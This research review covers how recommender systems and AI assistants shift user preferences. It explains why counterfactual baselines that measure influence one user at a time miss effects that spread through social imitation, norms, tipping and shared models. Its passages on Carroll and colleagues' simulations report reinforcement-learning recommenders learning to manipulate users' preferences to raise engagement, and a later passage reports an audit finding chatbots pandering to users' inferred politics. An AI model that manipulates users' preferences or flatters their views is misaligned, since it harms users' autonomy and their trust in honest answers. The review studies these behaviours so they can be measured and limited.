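# How AI systems shift shared preferences, and what individual counterfactual baselines miss

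## What is a user compared with when a system's influence is measured?

Recommender systems choose which few videos, songs or products each user sees from a stock too large to browse, and AI assistants increasingly do something similar with answers and advice. Both influence what users want, because wants change with experience and these systems supply much of that experience. Their designers, however, have mostly treated a user's wants as facts to discover and satisfy. Some AI safety research tries to measure and limit the systems' influence, usually by comparing a user with the same user in a world without the system. This comparison is harder when a system has many users. They influence one another, so what one user would have wanted without the system depends on whether the others still had it.

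In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) give the example of a casual listener whom YouTube's recommendations turn into an obsessed fan over a single weekend. By Sunday night she clicks more and watches longer, so the system has done well by the usual measures. Those measures cannot distinguish a system that learned what she liked from one that changed it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well, as long as the user stayed engaged.

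Comparing her tastes on Sunday with her tastes on Friday doesn't isolate the system's influence either. She might have found the band anyway, through a friend or a film soundtrack, and tastes change all the time for reasons the designer isn't responsible for. To credit or blame the system, a designer needs to know what she would have wanted on Sunday if the system had not served her.

Statisticians have a standard notation for such questions, the potential outcomes framework of Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. The *treatment* here is being served by the system, or by one particular version of it. Person $i$ has two potential outcomes: $Y_i(1)$, the preferences they would have with the treatment, and $Y_i(0)$, the preferences they would have without it. The system's effect on them is the difference, $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. Nobody can observe both outcomes. The listener spent her weekend with the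 feed, so her $Y_i(0)$ is missing. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025) notes that causal inference can therefore be treated as a missing-data problem. Designers try to fill the gap with a *counterfactual baseline*, the course a user's preferences would have taken without the system, and measure the system's influence against it.

### A penalty on induced shifts

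Carroll and colleagues build such a baseline into the training of a recommender. In their model, a user's preferences at time $t$ are a vector $u_t$. Each item the system could show is also a vector $x$, and its value to the user is the product $x^\top u_t$. At each step, the recommender's decision rule, called its *policy* $\pi$, produces a slate of items $s_t$. The user picks one item, $x_t$, and their internal state moves from $z_t$ to $z_{t+1}$. This state includes the user's preferences and anything else that affects their later behaviour.

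No platform can see $u_t$, so Carroll and colleagues infer it from clicks, assuming they know how preferences lead to choices. They train a neural network to output preferences that would explain the recorded choices, then use it to predict how preferences would change under a policy that nobody has deployed yet. This forecast starts from today, so it misses whatever earlier policies have already done to the user. To include those effects, they use the user's later clicks to estimate the user's initial preferences, then simulate how those preferences would have changed if a different policy had served the user from the first day.

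They decline to say which changes of preference are good. They name some "safe shifts" that they trust not to be especially harmful, and measure how far the induced shift departs from them:

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[ x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}} \right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user picks under $\pi$. For each item picked, the formula subtracts its value under the safe preferences from its value under the preferences the system induced, then adds up the differences. If the listener picks a metal track that she now values at 3 and would have valued at 1 under the safe preferences, that step adds 2. A folk song that she would value at 2 either way adds nothing. $D$ therefore reflects a change of taste only through the items she picks. It can also be negative, so it isn't strictly a "distance".

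Carroll and colleagues consider two candidates for $u^{\text{safe}}$. The first is the user's initial preferences $u_0$, held fixed, which they call very crude because it flags every change of mind as a possible problem. The second is the *natural preference shift*, which ideally would be how preferences develop in someone with direct access to all content, the capacity to process it, and full control over how their own preferences change. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so they instead use the preferences $u^{\text{rnd}}$ that the user would develop under random recommendations, which at least removes the influence of the recommender's aims. But random recommendations also shift preferences in their simulation. Preferences stay fairly diffuse, but they drift in the opposite direction to the shift caused by engagement-seeking policies.

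The full training objective subtracts both departures from engagement, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi}\right] - \nu_1 D(u^{\pi}, u_0) - \nu_2 D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{rnd}})$$

Because $D$ is a difference between two engagement terms, the whole expression simplifies to a weighted sum of three terms: the value of the chosen items under the user's induced preferences, under their initial preferences, and under the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. The experiments weight the three equally, which means $\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 1/3$. A policy then does well by finding items that the user likes now, would have liked at the start, and would also like if recommendations had been random.

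Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, since nobody has ground truth about a real person's preferences. Each simulated user's preferences are represented as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users drift towards preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. Around 80 and 270 degrees they choose less randomly, so a recommender can raise engagement by moving them there. To train and check the predictive network, the researchers generated 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each under a mixture of older policies. They compared a myopic policy, which maximises only the next step's reward, with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise reward over the whole run. The table gives cumulative scores averaged over 1,000 trajectories, for policies trained and scored with full knowledge of how the simulated users behave.

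| Policy | Value by induced preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning gets the most engagement, but from items that the same users would have valued negatively had they seen random recommendations. The penalty reverses this pattern. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, which seems to understate it, since a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is nearly 30%. The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is also less striking than it looks, because penalised training maximises that sum.

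The more useful result is for designers who do not know the users' true dynamics. A penalised policy trained only against a learned model of users still scored 15.52 on the true simulated users, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised policy trained the same way. When the learned model was also used for scoring, the unpenalised policy from the table scored 8.91 instead of 6.33, which overrated the worst policy but did not change the ranking. These results come from an environment that the researchers designed so that reinforcement learning would have an incentive to manipulate users and would learn to do so. Real platforms may differ in both respects.

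### An objective that leaves preferences out

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the reward for changing a user's preferences instead of penalizing the change. They call a part of the world *delicate state* if it is both subtle, meaning hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Users' preferences are their standard example. It is hard to specify which preferences a user ought to have, and a system that earns more reward when users have certain preferences has an incentive to produce those preferences.

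An action can raise a system's reward along several causal paths. Showing the listener a track may earn a click today because she already likes that sort of thing. It may also change her taste and so earn clicks next week. A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects that do not pass through the delicate state. To compute it, the designer fixes a *default action* $\bar{a}$ and works out how the delicate state $Z$ would develop if the system took that action; call the result $Z_{\bar{a}}$. The designer then scores each candidate action $a$ by the return

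$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar{a}},\, a}$$

This is the return from taking $a$ now and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, computed as if preferences had developed as they would under the default. (The objective equals this return only up to a constant that does not depend on $a$.) The calculation bases next week's clicks on the tastes the listener would have had anyway, so changing her tastes does not increase the system's return.

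The designer still has to estimate $Z_{\bar{a}}$, and Farquhar and colleagues offer three baselines for the purpose:

- **Policy baseline:** simulate how preferences would develop from the present state under some trustworthy alternative policy.
- **State baseline:** skip the policy and write down a rule for how preferences tend to move from one step to the next.
- **Fixed state:** hold preferences where they are, or at their recorded starting point.

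They regard the policy baseline as the most principled, provided the designer can simulate the full system well enough.

The baselines for path-specific objectives resemble those for the penalty. A fixed state corresponds to initial preferences, and a policy baseline with a random policy corresponds to the natural preference shift. But the methods use the baseline differently. The penalty lowers a policy's score for any departure from the safe course, whatever the cause. A path-specific objective only removes the system's incentive to cause a departure, without lowering the score if one occurs, so preferences may still shift as a side effect of the system pursuing something else. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that this is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unmotivated side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. The starting points differ too. The policy baseline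 branches off from the user's state at the present decision, so it includes anything the system did to her before today, whereas Carroll and colleagues' method turns the clock back to remove those earlier effects.

### Where the other users drop out

The dynamics in Carroll and colleagues' model have the form

$$\mathbb{P}(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, s_t)$$

A user's next internal state depends only on that user's last state and the slate that user saw. The policy chooses the slate from the same user's history of slates and choices, so other users have no effect. If a listener's friend is switched from an engagement-seeking feed to a random one, the listener's preferences develop exactly as before. "Random recommendations for this user" and "random recommendations for everyone" therefore produce the same $u^{\text{rnd}}$, and a designer never has to choose between them. The paper does not state this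 consequence, but it follows from the form of the dynamics. The paper does show the distribution of preferences across a cohort of 1,000 users, but it simulates each user separately.

The initial value of $z_t$ can include whatever the listener has heard from her friends. After that, each new value can depend only on the previous one and her own slate, so later changes in what her friends see cannot affect her in the model.

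With real data, a baseline could replace the feed for one user or for everyone, and it would replace it for one user by default. A platform records each user while it serves all the others, so a model fitted to those records and given random slates for one user would predict how that user's preferences change while their friends still have the feed. Carroll and colleagues don't discuss this; it is an inference from their method.

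The path-specific definition leaves open whether other users count. $Z$ can cover the preferences of a whole population, so the answer depends on what a designer puts into $Z$ and on whose recommendations the default action replaces.

The general name for what the 2022 penalty takes for granted is the *no-interference assumption*: each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. Write $w_i$ for person $i$'s treatment, 1 or 0, and $w_{-i}$ for the list of everyone else's treatments. In the form that Bhadra and Schweinberger give it, the assumption says that

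$$Y_i(w_i; w_{-i}) = Y_i(w_i; w'_{-i})$$

for every person $i$, every $w_i$, and any two lists $w_{-i}$ and $w'_{-i}$. It forms part of the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA, on which most textbook causal inference rests. *Interference* is the failure of this equation: one person's outcome depends on the treatment given to others.

If the equation holds, two potential outcomes per person are enough, but otherwise $Y_i$ must be written as a function of everyone's treatment. With just the listener and one friend, the system may serve both, only her, only the friend, or neither, and her taste in music could differ in each of these four cases. Each additional user doubles the number of cases, because that user may or may not have the feed. With $n$ users, each person therefore has $2^n$ potential outcomes, which is more than a million for twenty users. Researchers observe only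 one of these outcomes for each person. Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, note that researchers can define practically innumerable treatment effects from the potential outcomes, with no single obvious one to target.

So "without the system" no longer picks out one world. Two readings matter most, and since the literature on AI influence has no settled names for them, plain labels will do. Write $\mathbf{1}$ for "the system serves everyone else" and $\mathbf{0}$ for "it serves nobody else". The *one-user comparison* withdraws the system from one user while everyone else keeps it:

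$$Y_i(1; \mathbf{1}) - Y_i(0; \mathbf{1})$$

The *all-user comparison* withdraws it from everyone at once:

$$Y_i(1; \mathbf{1}) - Y_i(0; \mathbf{0})$$

Both readings start from the world as it is and differ only in the baseline. The 2022 penalty uses a random feed as the baseline instead of no feed. A treatment of 0 then means "receives random recommendations", and the same two readings are still possible.

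Suppose two of the listener's friends found the band through the same feed and now talk about it every day. If only she loses the feed, she still hears about the band from them, so her baseline already includes much enthusiasm for it and the system appears to have had little effect. If all three lose the feed, the band may never come up. The two comparisons give the same result under the no-interference assumption. Otherwise they can differ, by an amount that depends on how strongly users influence one another.

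Each comparison has a counterpart in the statistics of interference. A *direct effect* is the effect of a person's own treatment on that person, given how others are treated. Hu and colleagues average it over the random treatments that everyone else receives in an experiment. The one-user comparison is the extreme case in which everyone else receives the system for certain. An *indirect effect* is the effect of a person's treatment on everyone else, and it is zero when there is no interference. The all-user comparison, averaged over people, is what Bhadra and Schweinberger call the global average treatment effect, or total treatment effect. It is the average outcome when everyone receives the treatment minus the average outcome when nobody does. They say it is useful because companies and governments often have to decide whether to roll something out to a whole population.

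### Later work

The penalty and the path-specific objective both date from 2022. Some later work considers the other users, but it seldom uses them as a baseline for measuring influence.

Kanwal and Tran come closest to the original proposals, and consider AI assistants as well as feeds. They compare a user's expected preferences under the system's policy with those expected under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, and limit the difference both at each step and in total over time. They allow baselines other than the absence of a system, and suggest that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor. Their formal model contains one human. For systems with many users, they say alignment becomes a joint control problem over coupled human trajectories, with indirect effects that cannot be reduced to individual optimisation, and they leave this problem open.

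Work on opinion dynamics models how views spread through a social network, so it includes users' influence on one another, but it mostly addresses other questions. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), a user who clicks on a recommendation moves to a weighted mixture of their original opinion, their neighbours' current opinions and the recommended content. For a user who does not click, the mixture leaves out the recommended content. The platform can therefore affect a user who ignores its recommendations, through neighbours who follow theirs. The paper studies how users can limit the recommender's influence themselves. Under certain conditions, a user who clicks less after each large drift eventually stops clicking altogether, which ends the recommender's direct influence but not its influence through neighbours. The paper measures drift from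 the user's original opinion, so the result also includes any change the neighbours would have caused without the platform.

A network and a baseline appear together in Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*. For a single topic, their model has user $i$'s opinion $o_i$ change at the rate

$$\dot{o}_i = -\sum_j L_{ij}\, o_j - a_i (o_i - b_i) + (r_i - o_i)$$

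The first term pulls the user towards their neighbours, with the matrix $L$ recording who influences whom and how strongly. The second pulls the user back to an inner belief $b_i$ with strength $a_i$, and the third pulls the user towards the recommendation $r_i$. The recommender's objective rewards matching recommendations to users' opinions, which is a proxy for engagement. It penalises extreme opinions and the squared distance between opinions and the "uncontrolled equilibrium", where everyone's opinions would settle without the recommendation term.

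The equilibrium leaves out the recommendation term for all users at once, so it is in effect an all-user baseline. Mariano and Frasca introduce the cost to keep the opinions people express in line with their inner beliefs, and do not present the equilibrium as a baseline of this kind. Deleting the recommendation term for one person and keeping it for the rest would give a one-user baseline from the same equations, and the two baselines would generally differ if users influence each other. Their baseline is also an end state rather than a path over time, so someone whose opinion is still settling on its own adds to the cost even if the recommender has had no effect on them.

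A follow-up by Mariano and Frasca (September 2026), *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, keeps the same cost function. It cites Carroll and colleagues as related work on preference shifts that does not address this control problem, one of the few links between the two lines of research. The best policy in this model may need the opinions of the entire network to decide what to show a single user, so the paper focuses on designing policies that use only part of that information, at some loss of performance. Limiting what the policy observes does not make the baseline easier to obtain, because computing that equilibrium still requires knowing every user's inner belief, how firmly each user holds to it, and how strongly each user influences every other.

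## How does influence on one user reach others through people?

The matrix in Mariano and Frasca's model doesn't show why users influence one another. The reason matters when building a baseline because some influence can spread from a single visible choice, while some has no effect until people know what their neighbours have heard.

### Imitation

Nobody has time to hear every song, so people treat others' choices as evidence of quality. Suppose a feed shows a listener a new band and she plays the band's album. The public play count goes up. A stranger who has never used the feed sees the higher count, takes it as a sign that the album is good, and plays it too. The next person sees even stronger evidence, although nobody has learned anything new about the music.

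In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same market several times to isolate this effect. They built a website called Music Lab with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a site popular with teenagers. Visitors chose songs to hear, rated them from one to five stars, and could then download them. In the independent condition, they saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social influence condition, they also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds". Every world started with zero downloads, and visitors saw only the counts from their own world, so each world was a separate run of the same market with similar people.

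A song's share of downloads in the independent condition served as the measure of its quality. To measure unpredictability, the researchers took the average gap between a song's market shares across all pairs of worlds:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{\binom{W}{2}} \sum_{j<k} \left| m_{i,j} - m_{i,k} \right|$$

Here $m_{i,j}$ is song $i$'s share of downloads in world $j$, and $W$ is the number of worlds. A song with 10% of downloads in one world and 2% in another contributes 0.08 for that pair of worlds. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly split the independent group into random halves and measured the same gap between the halves.

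Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent condition, and a song's success varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent condition. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

In that first experiment, each visitor saw the songs in a grid, in random order. A second experiment listed them in one column from most to least downloaded, and both inequality and unpredictability rose. Salganik and colleagues attribute the rise to stronger social influence, but part of it may have occurred because people tend to try whatever is at the top of a list. Either way, a platform decides whether to sort by popularity, and doing so here magnified small early differences.

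False popularity can become real when people copy it. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the song popularity that participants saw. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the inversion did not hold for the market as a whole.

In Salganik and colleagues' experiment, eight reruns of the same market produced eight different charts. They don't discuss baselines, but their result implies that even if nobody had the feed, the listener could have developed any of a range of tastes. A baseline simulated only once gives one draw from that range. The experiment recorded downloads, and each person could take part only once, so it can't show that anyone's taste changed for longer than a visit. The researchers expect social influence to be stronger outside their website, where marketing and reviews add to it and people can share their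 opinions.

### Norms and common knowledge

People also follow others when they have nothing to learn from them. A woman who already thinks domestic violence is wrong may keep quiet because she expects her neighbours to shun her for speaking up. Persuading her that it is wrong won't help, but she will speak once she expects the neighbours to back her. They may be waiting for the same assurance about her. *Common knowledge* would free them all to speak. It exists when everyone knows something, knows that others know it, and so on. A public announcement can create it at once because each listener knows that the others are listening too.

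Eric Arias tested this in 2013 in San Bartolomé Quialana, a town of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca, Mexico. He published the study in 2019, and Kumar summarises it in *How Media Influence Social Norms*. Arias worked with a regional organisation to produce an hour-long audio drama about a loving husband who turns violent. The script condemned violence against women and told listeners that the people of Quialana believed it was wrong.

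The loudspeaker on top of the town hall broadcast the drama once, but hills block the sound from part of the town. Arias invited randomly chosen households within earshot to hear the broadcast together at a community meeting, while the rest could listen from home. He gave randomly chosen households out of earshot the drama on a CD to play privately. The people delivering the CDs hid any sign of other recipients and hinted that the household might be the only one. The remaining households out of earshot received nothing.

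Over the next few days, interviewers surveyed 340 people in 200 households. Private listening had no discernible effect compared with receiving nothing. But people invited to the public meeting scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than the CD group on an index of six outcomes, where a higher score means more rejection of violence and support for equality. They were about 20 percentage points more likely to say they would step in or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife, and about 20 points more likely to sign a petition for a women's support group. As an explanation based on common knowledge would predict, the largest gap among the survey's measures of belief, about 0.65 standard deviations, was in whether people thought the *community* saw the violence as a serious problem.

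Only about one in four invited households went to the meeting, but people learned from the invitation that others would be listening. Households that were merely within earshot moved in the same direction, so being in the room with neighbours was not essential. The evidence on what people would do was stronger for the meeting group. However, public listeners became more pessimistic about whether violence would decline. Arias suggests that the drama may also have made it common knowledge how widespread the violence was.

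Arias randomised the CDs on one side of the hills and the invitations on the other, but not which side households lived on. The finding that private listening had no effect therefore rests on a randomised comparison, but the contrast between public and private listening does not. If attitudes in the two parts of town already differed, the drama did not cause all of that contrast. Arias found the areas similar on a range of household characteristics, and the results held among households within 300 metres of the town hall. Still, the study covers one town, one sensitive subject and one hour of audio, and a survey of this size could miss a modest effect of private listening. People who know that their neighbours heard the drama may also give the answers they think they should. Arias replies that a change in what people will say is already a change in the norm.

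Even with these doubts, it is the sharpest case against measuring influence person by person. When influence spreads by imitation, the first listener's own exposure changes her, and a designer who checks users one at a time will at least find that change. In Quialana there was nothing of the kind to find. Treat hearing the drama as the treatment. A household with a CD, believing itself the only one, was then close to this comparison:

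$$Y_i(1; \mathbf{0}) - Y_i(0; \mathbf{0}) \approx 0$$

If we added up these zero effects across the town, we would predict that a broadcast has no effect. The one-user comparison might also show little effect. A woman who missed the broadcast but knew that her whole street had heard it would expect much the same of her neighbours as if she had listened herself, so withdrawing the drama from her alone would change little. This follows from the common-knowledge account, but Arias had no group that could test it.

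If every household had played the CD alone, everyone would have heard the drama, just as they would have from a broadcast to the whole town. The notation would list the same treatments in both cases, yet Arias's results suggest that the outcomes would differ. A baseline for norms therefore has to specify what people know about one another's treatment as well as who receives it.

### Tipping

A convention, such as a name for something, lasts because anyone who drops it alone is worse off. A group that refuses to follow it can change this, because the convention fails whenever someone meets one of the group's members. When enough of a person's recent meetings have gone that way, they do better by switching, and each person who switches makes the old convention fail more often for everyone else. If the group is too small, the convention recovers.

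In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired members at random and showed both partners a picture of a face. The partners earned money if they typed the same name for the face and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then introduced confederates who pushed a different one.

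The experiment had five trials, each with one group below the predicted tipping point of about 25% confederates and one at or above it. The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%. In the groups below 25%, an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the final round. In the groups with minorities of 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the ordinary participants adopted it. In one trial, the group that succeeded had only one more confederate than the group that failed.

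Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value. Their own model gives a lower threshold when people remember fewer past meetings, and a slightly higher one when people are attached to the old convention. Later work supports the general pattern better than the exact number. In *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and found average tipping points of 24% in models and 27% in empirical studies, but tipping was possible anywhere from 10% to 43%. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that the threshold in populations of AI agents depends on which two conventions compete. For one pair, it was 3% in one direction and over 63% in the other.

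*Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, 2022) presents a harder challenge. In experiments around the 2020 US elections, participants coordinated on a choice and then faced pressure to switch. Some groups chose between neutral labels and others between partisan images, with the same payoffs. Groups with neutral labels were slow to settle on a norm but quick to switch. Partisan images helped groups settle faster but undermined the switch. A threshold measured on names for a face may therefore be a poor guide to anything people consider part of their identity.

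Tipping can also depend on what people know about each other's preferences. In *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* (VoxEU), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler describe an experiment with 54 "societies" of 20 people. Members paid a penalty for differing from the majority, while their preferences gradually shifted until nearly everyone would have been better off under a new norm. In six societies, switching was worthwhile only once 43% of members had deviated; no more than 20% ever did, and the old norm remained. The norm changed in ten of twelve societies that had the same threshold but were given either precise public information about members' preferences or a poll.

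So almost everyone's preferences can shift while their behaviour stays the same, and their behaviour can then change quickly once the shift is public. A method that infers preferences from choices, as Carroll and colleagues' does, could miss the shift when it happens and date it to the later change in behaviour. Andreoni and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their result wherever conformity governs the recorded choices.

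The main difficulty in applying Centola's experiment to AI influence is that the confederates were committed to pushing the new name, while a user whom an assistant has nudged towards a new opinion may drop it after an evening with friends. In the groups where confederates made up less than 25%, the few participants who adopted the new name all eventually returned to the old one.

### Private conversations with an assistant

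A chat with an assistant doesn't show the user what other people chose, and it isn't broadcast to a group. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) notes that the major companion platforms, including ChatGPT by its count, operate as private one-to-one chats without an audience. In this respect, an assistant looks much like Arias's CD.

In one respect it is even less public, since the CDs were at least identical. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes an audit in which AI-generated users with different politics talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The users never stated their ideology, but the audit found consistent evidence of pandering to it. *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* (Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) identified a similar problem in advertising. Milano points out that passengers on the London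 Underground all see the same posters and can compare notes, whereas users of a personalised service don't know what anyone else has been shown. Thousands of people could change their minds in the same direction and each think they were alone. *Community by Design* (2025) uses game theory to argue that beliefs people merely happen to share do not create shared expectations.

The opposite case starts from the fact that everyone knows how widely people use these systems. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* compares them to the printing press and suggests that AI answers, including those at the top of Google's search results, could rebuild a shared reality. If a user knows that her neighbours ask the same assistant, the answer she gets is also evidence of what they have heard.

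This works only if she also thinks they got roughly the same answer, and thinks that they think so too. Widespread use doesn't establish that, and personalisation counts against it. But she doesn't need to be certain. Literal common knowledge is an absurdly strict condition, as *Community by Design* acknowledges, and game theorists often use *p-common belief* instead, in which everyone believes something with probability at least $p$, believes with probability at least $p$ that everyone else does, and so on. Personalisation lowers $p$, but not necessarily to zero. A variant of Arias's experiment could measure how much these beliefs matter by giving every participant the same answer from an assistant in private and telling only half of them that everyone received it.

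People can also conform to an AI agent when no other person is present. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants shared a persuasive conversation with a second AI agent. They were more likely to accept the argument when that agent came to accept it partway through than when it held out. This seems at odds with the Oaxaca result, where a script full of claims about what the townspeople believed had no measurable effect in private. Watching someone give way may be more convincing than hearing that others agree, or the 2025 study's topic may have been less sensitive.

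Private persuasion can work on some questions. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgment that persisted for 14 days, while conformity to other people typically fades within about three days. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes. Other people can see some political behaviour.

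Once a private conversation changes what someone does in front of others, imitation and tipping can spread the change without further involvement from the assistant. Neither mechanism requires anyone to know what an assistant told anyone else. Centola's participants saw only their own partner's choice and didn't know how many people were in the group. Music Lab's visitors saw download counts but never met. Of the mechanisms here, only coordination through publicity clearly weakens when the conversations are private.

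### Do people pass on what they learn from AI?

The clearest evidence that people pass on what they learn from AI comes from a puzzle game. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, paid 1,155 people to find routes through networks of rewards and losses. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards later, which people rarely discover because they avoid losses. The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were AI systems that had learned the strategy. Later generations were all human, and each player in them saw the average scores of five players from the generation before, chose one to learn from, and then recorded a demonstration for the next generation.

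In the second generation of the mixed populations, 90% of players chose to learn from a machine, without being told which demonstrators were machines. Later generations had no machines to watch, but the strategy lasted to the final generation in 9 of the 15 populations. In the other six, it spread to people and then died out. In the all-human populations, one player in 600 discovered the strategy. The AI influenced players in the last three generations only through other people, so measuring each person's own contact with the system would have missed that influence.

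This was an easy case for transmission, because players could see who scored best. In the study's simulations, the machines' advantage disappeared when learners copied someone at random. People have no comparable scores to guide them when they pick up tastes or political views from others.

Opinions are harder to trace from person to person. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people prepare for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that opposed their view, supported it or stayed balanced. Those who had faced opposition changed their opinions more. Those who had received support used more agreeable language with their human partner, so a private chat affected how they treated someone else later. However, the study's research questions concern the chatbot's user and leave open whether the partner's views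 changed.

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents met in random pairs for 40 rounds and described the same abstract shape. When agents made up 12.5% of the group, members agreed more than in all-human groups and settled on human descriptions, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". Agreement weakened at 33% and 50%. It recovered at 75%, but the groups then settled on the agents' descriptions, with words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Even at 33%, agents had an outsized influence on vocabulary, contributing about 61% of the final words. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents starting with similar descriptions and changing them less than people did. The agents thus behaved somewhat like Centola's confederates, though they had no orders to hold firm.

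The experiment was small, with only three agents in the 12.5% condition. The share of agents also wasn't decisive, since agreement was about as strong with a weaker model at 33% as it had been at 12.5%. People met both the agents and each other, so the experiment can't show whether they took a word directly from an agent or from another person who had met one.

Outside the laboratory, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested whether community forecasts on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts of future events, had drifted towards the biases of language models. It found no evidence that they had. Forecasts did tend to move in the same direction as the models' predictions, with a correlation of 0.20, but the link disappeared after the analysis accounted for both moving towards the truth. The test had a statistical power of only 23%, so it would probably have missed a small effect.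 Metaculus forecasters are also experienced and have good reasons to distrust a chatbot's guess, and the site reports a median, which barely moves if a minority copies a chatbot.

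## How does influence on one user reach others through shared software and content?

Two people who use the same software can influence each other without copying, persuading or even knowing about each other. One user's clicks become training data for the system that selects what the other sees. Creators also notice what the system promotes and make more of it, and some of that content reaches people who don't use the system.

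### One click in a shared model

Suppose the listener plays a metal track to the end. As in Carroll and colleagues' model, many recommenders represent users and items as vectors, known as *embeddings*, and score an item by multiplying its vector by the user's. Write $p_a$ for the listener's embedding and $q$ for the track's. The system predicted a score of $p_a^\top q$, and she liked the track more than that by an amount $e$. A standard training step then corrects the track's embedding:

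$$q \leftarrow q + \eta\, e\, p_a$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the correction. The platform keeps only one embedding for the track, so the correction changes everyone's score for it. For another user with embedding $p_b$, the score changes by

$$\eta\, e\, p_b^\top p_a$$

In this example, the first number in each embedding stands for metal and the second for folk, and the listener is at (0.9, 0.1). If $e$ is 0.6 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the track's score rises by 0.045 for a stranger at (0.8, 0.3) and falls by about 0.022 for a folk fan at (−0.5, 0.9). If the rise puts the track in the stranger's feed, the stranger's reaction trains the system again. Real recommenders have many more stages than this simplified textbook model, but the same thing can happen wherever users share item embeddings.

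Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, express the idea in potential outcomes. Let $w$ list which of two algorithms, 1 (new) or 0 (old), serves each user. In their model, user $i$'s outcome is

$$Y_i(w) = \beta_{w_i} + \delta_{w_i} M + \sum_j k_{ij}\, \gamma_{w_i w_j}$$

The first term is the basic performance of the user's own algorithm, and the second is its gain from having $M$ items to choose from. The sum is its gain from other users' data, where $k_{ij}$ measures how much user $j$'s behaviour informs user $i$'s recommendations. Brennan and colleagues expect $k_{ij}$ to be larger for users with similar tastes and negligible for users who would never receive the same items. The term $\gamma_{01}$ is what a user on the old algorithm gains from the data of a user on the new one. If it differs from $\gamma_{00}$,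 the no-interference assumption fails.

### When both sides of a test share data

Platforms compare algorithms in A/B tests, which give a random group of users the new algorithm and the rest the old one. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, argues that these tests routinely violate SUTVA because both algorithms train on one pool of data. Platforms pool the data because it is easier to engineer and gives each algorithm more to train on. Interference can occur even if neither algorithm is retrained during the test, if both use embeddings that the platform keeps updating.

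Jeunen simulated several algorithms choosing among 11 items, with true click rates between 5% and 15%, over two million rounds. "Greedy" algorithms always pick the item that looks best so far, while others sometimes try uncertain items to learn more. When the algorithms pooled their data, the greedy ones did very well because they learned from clicks the exploring algorithms had collected. When each algorithm learned only from its own data, Thompson sampling, which explores, did best, and another exploring algorithm rose from worst to second best.

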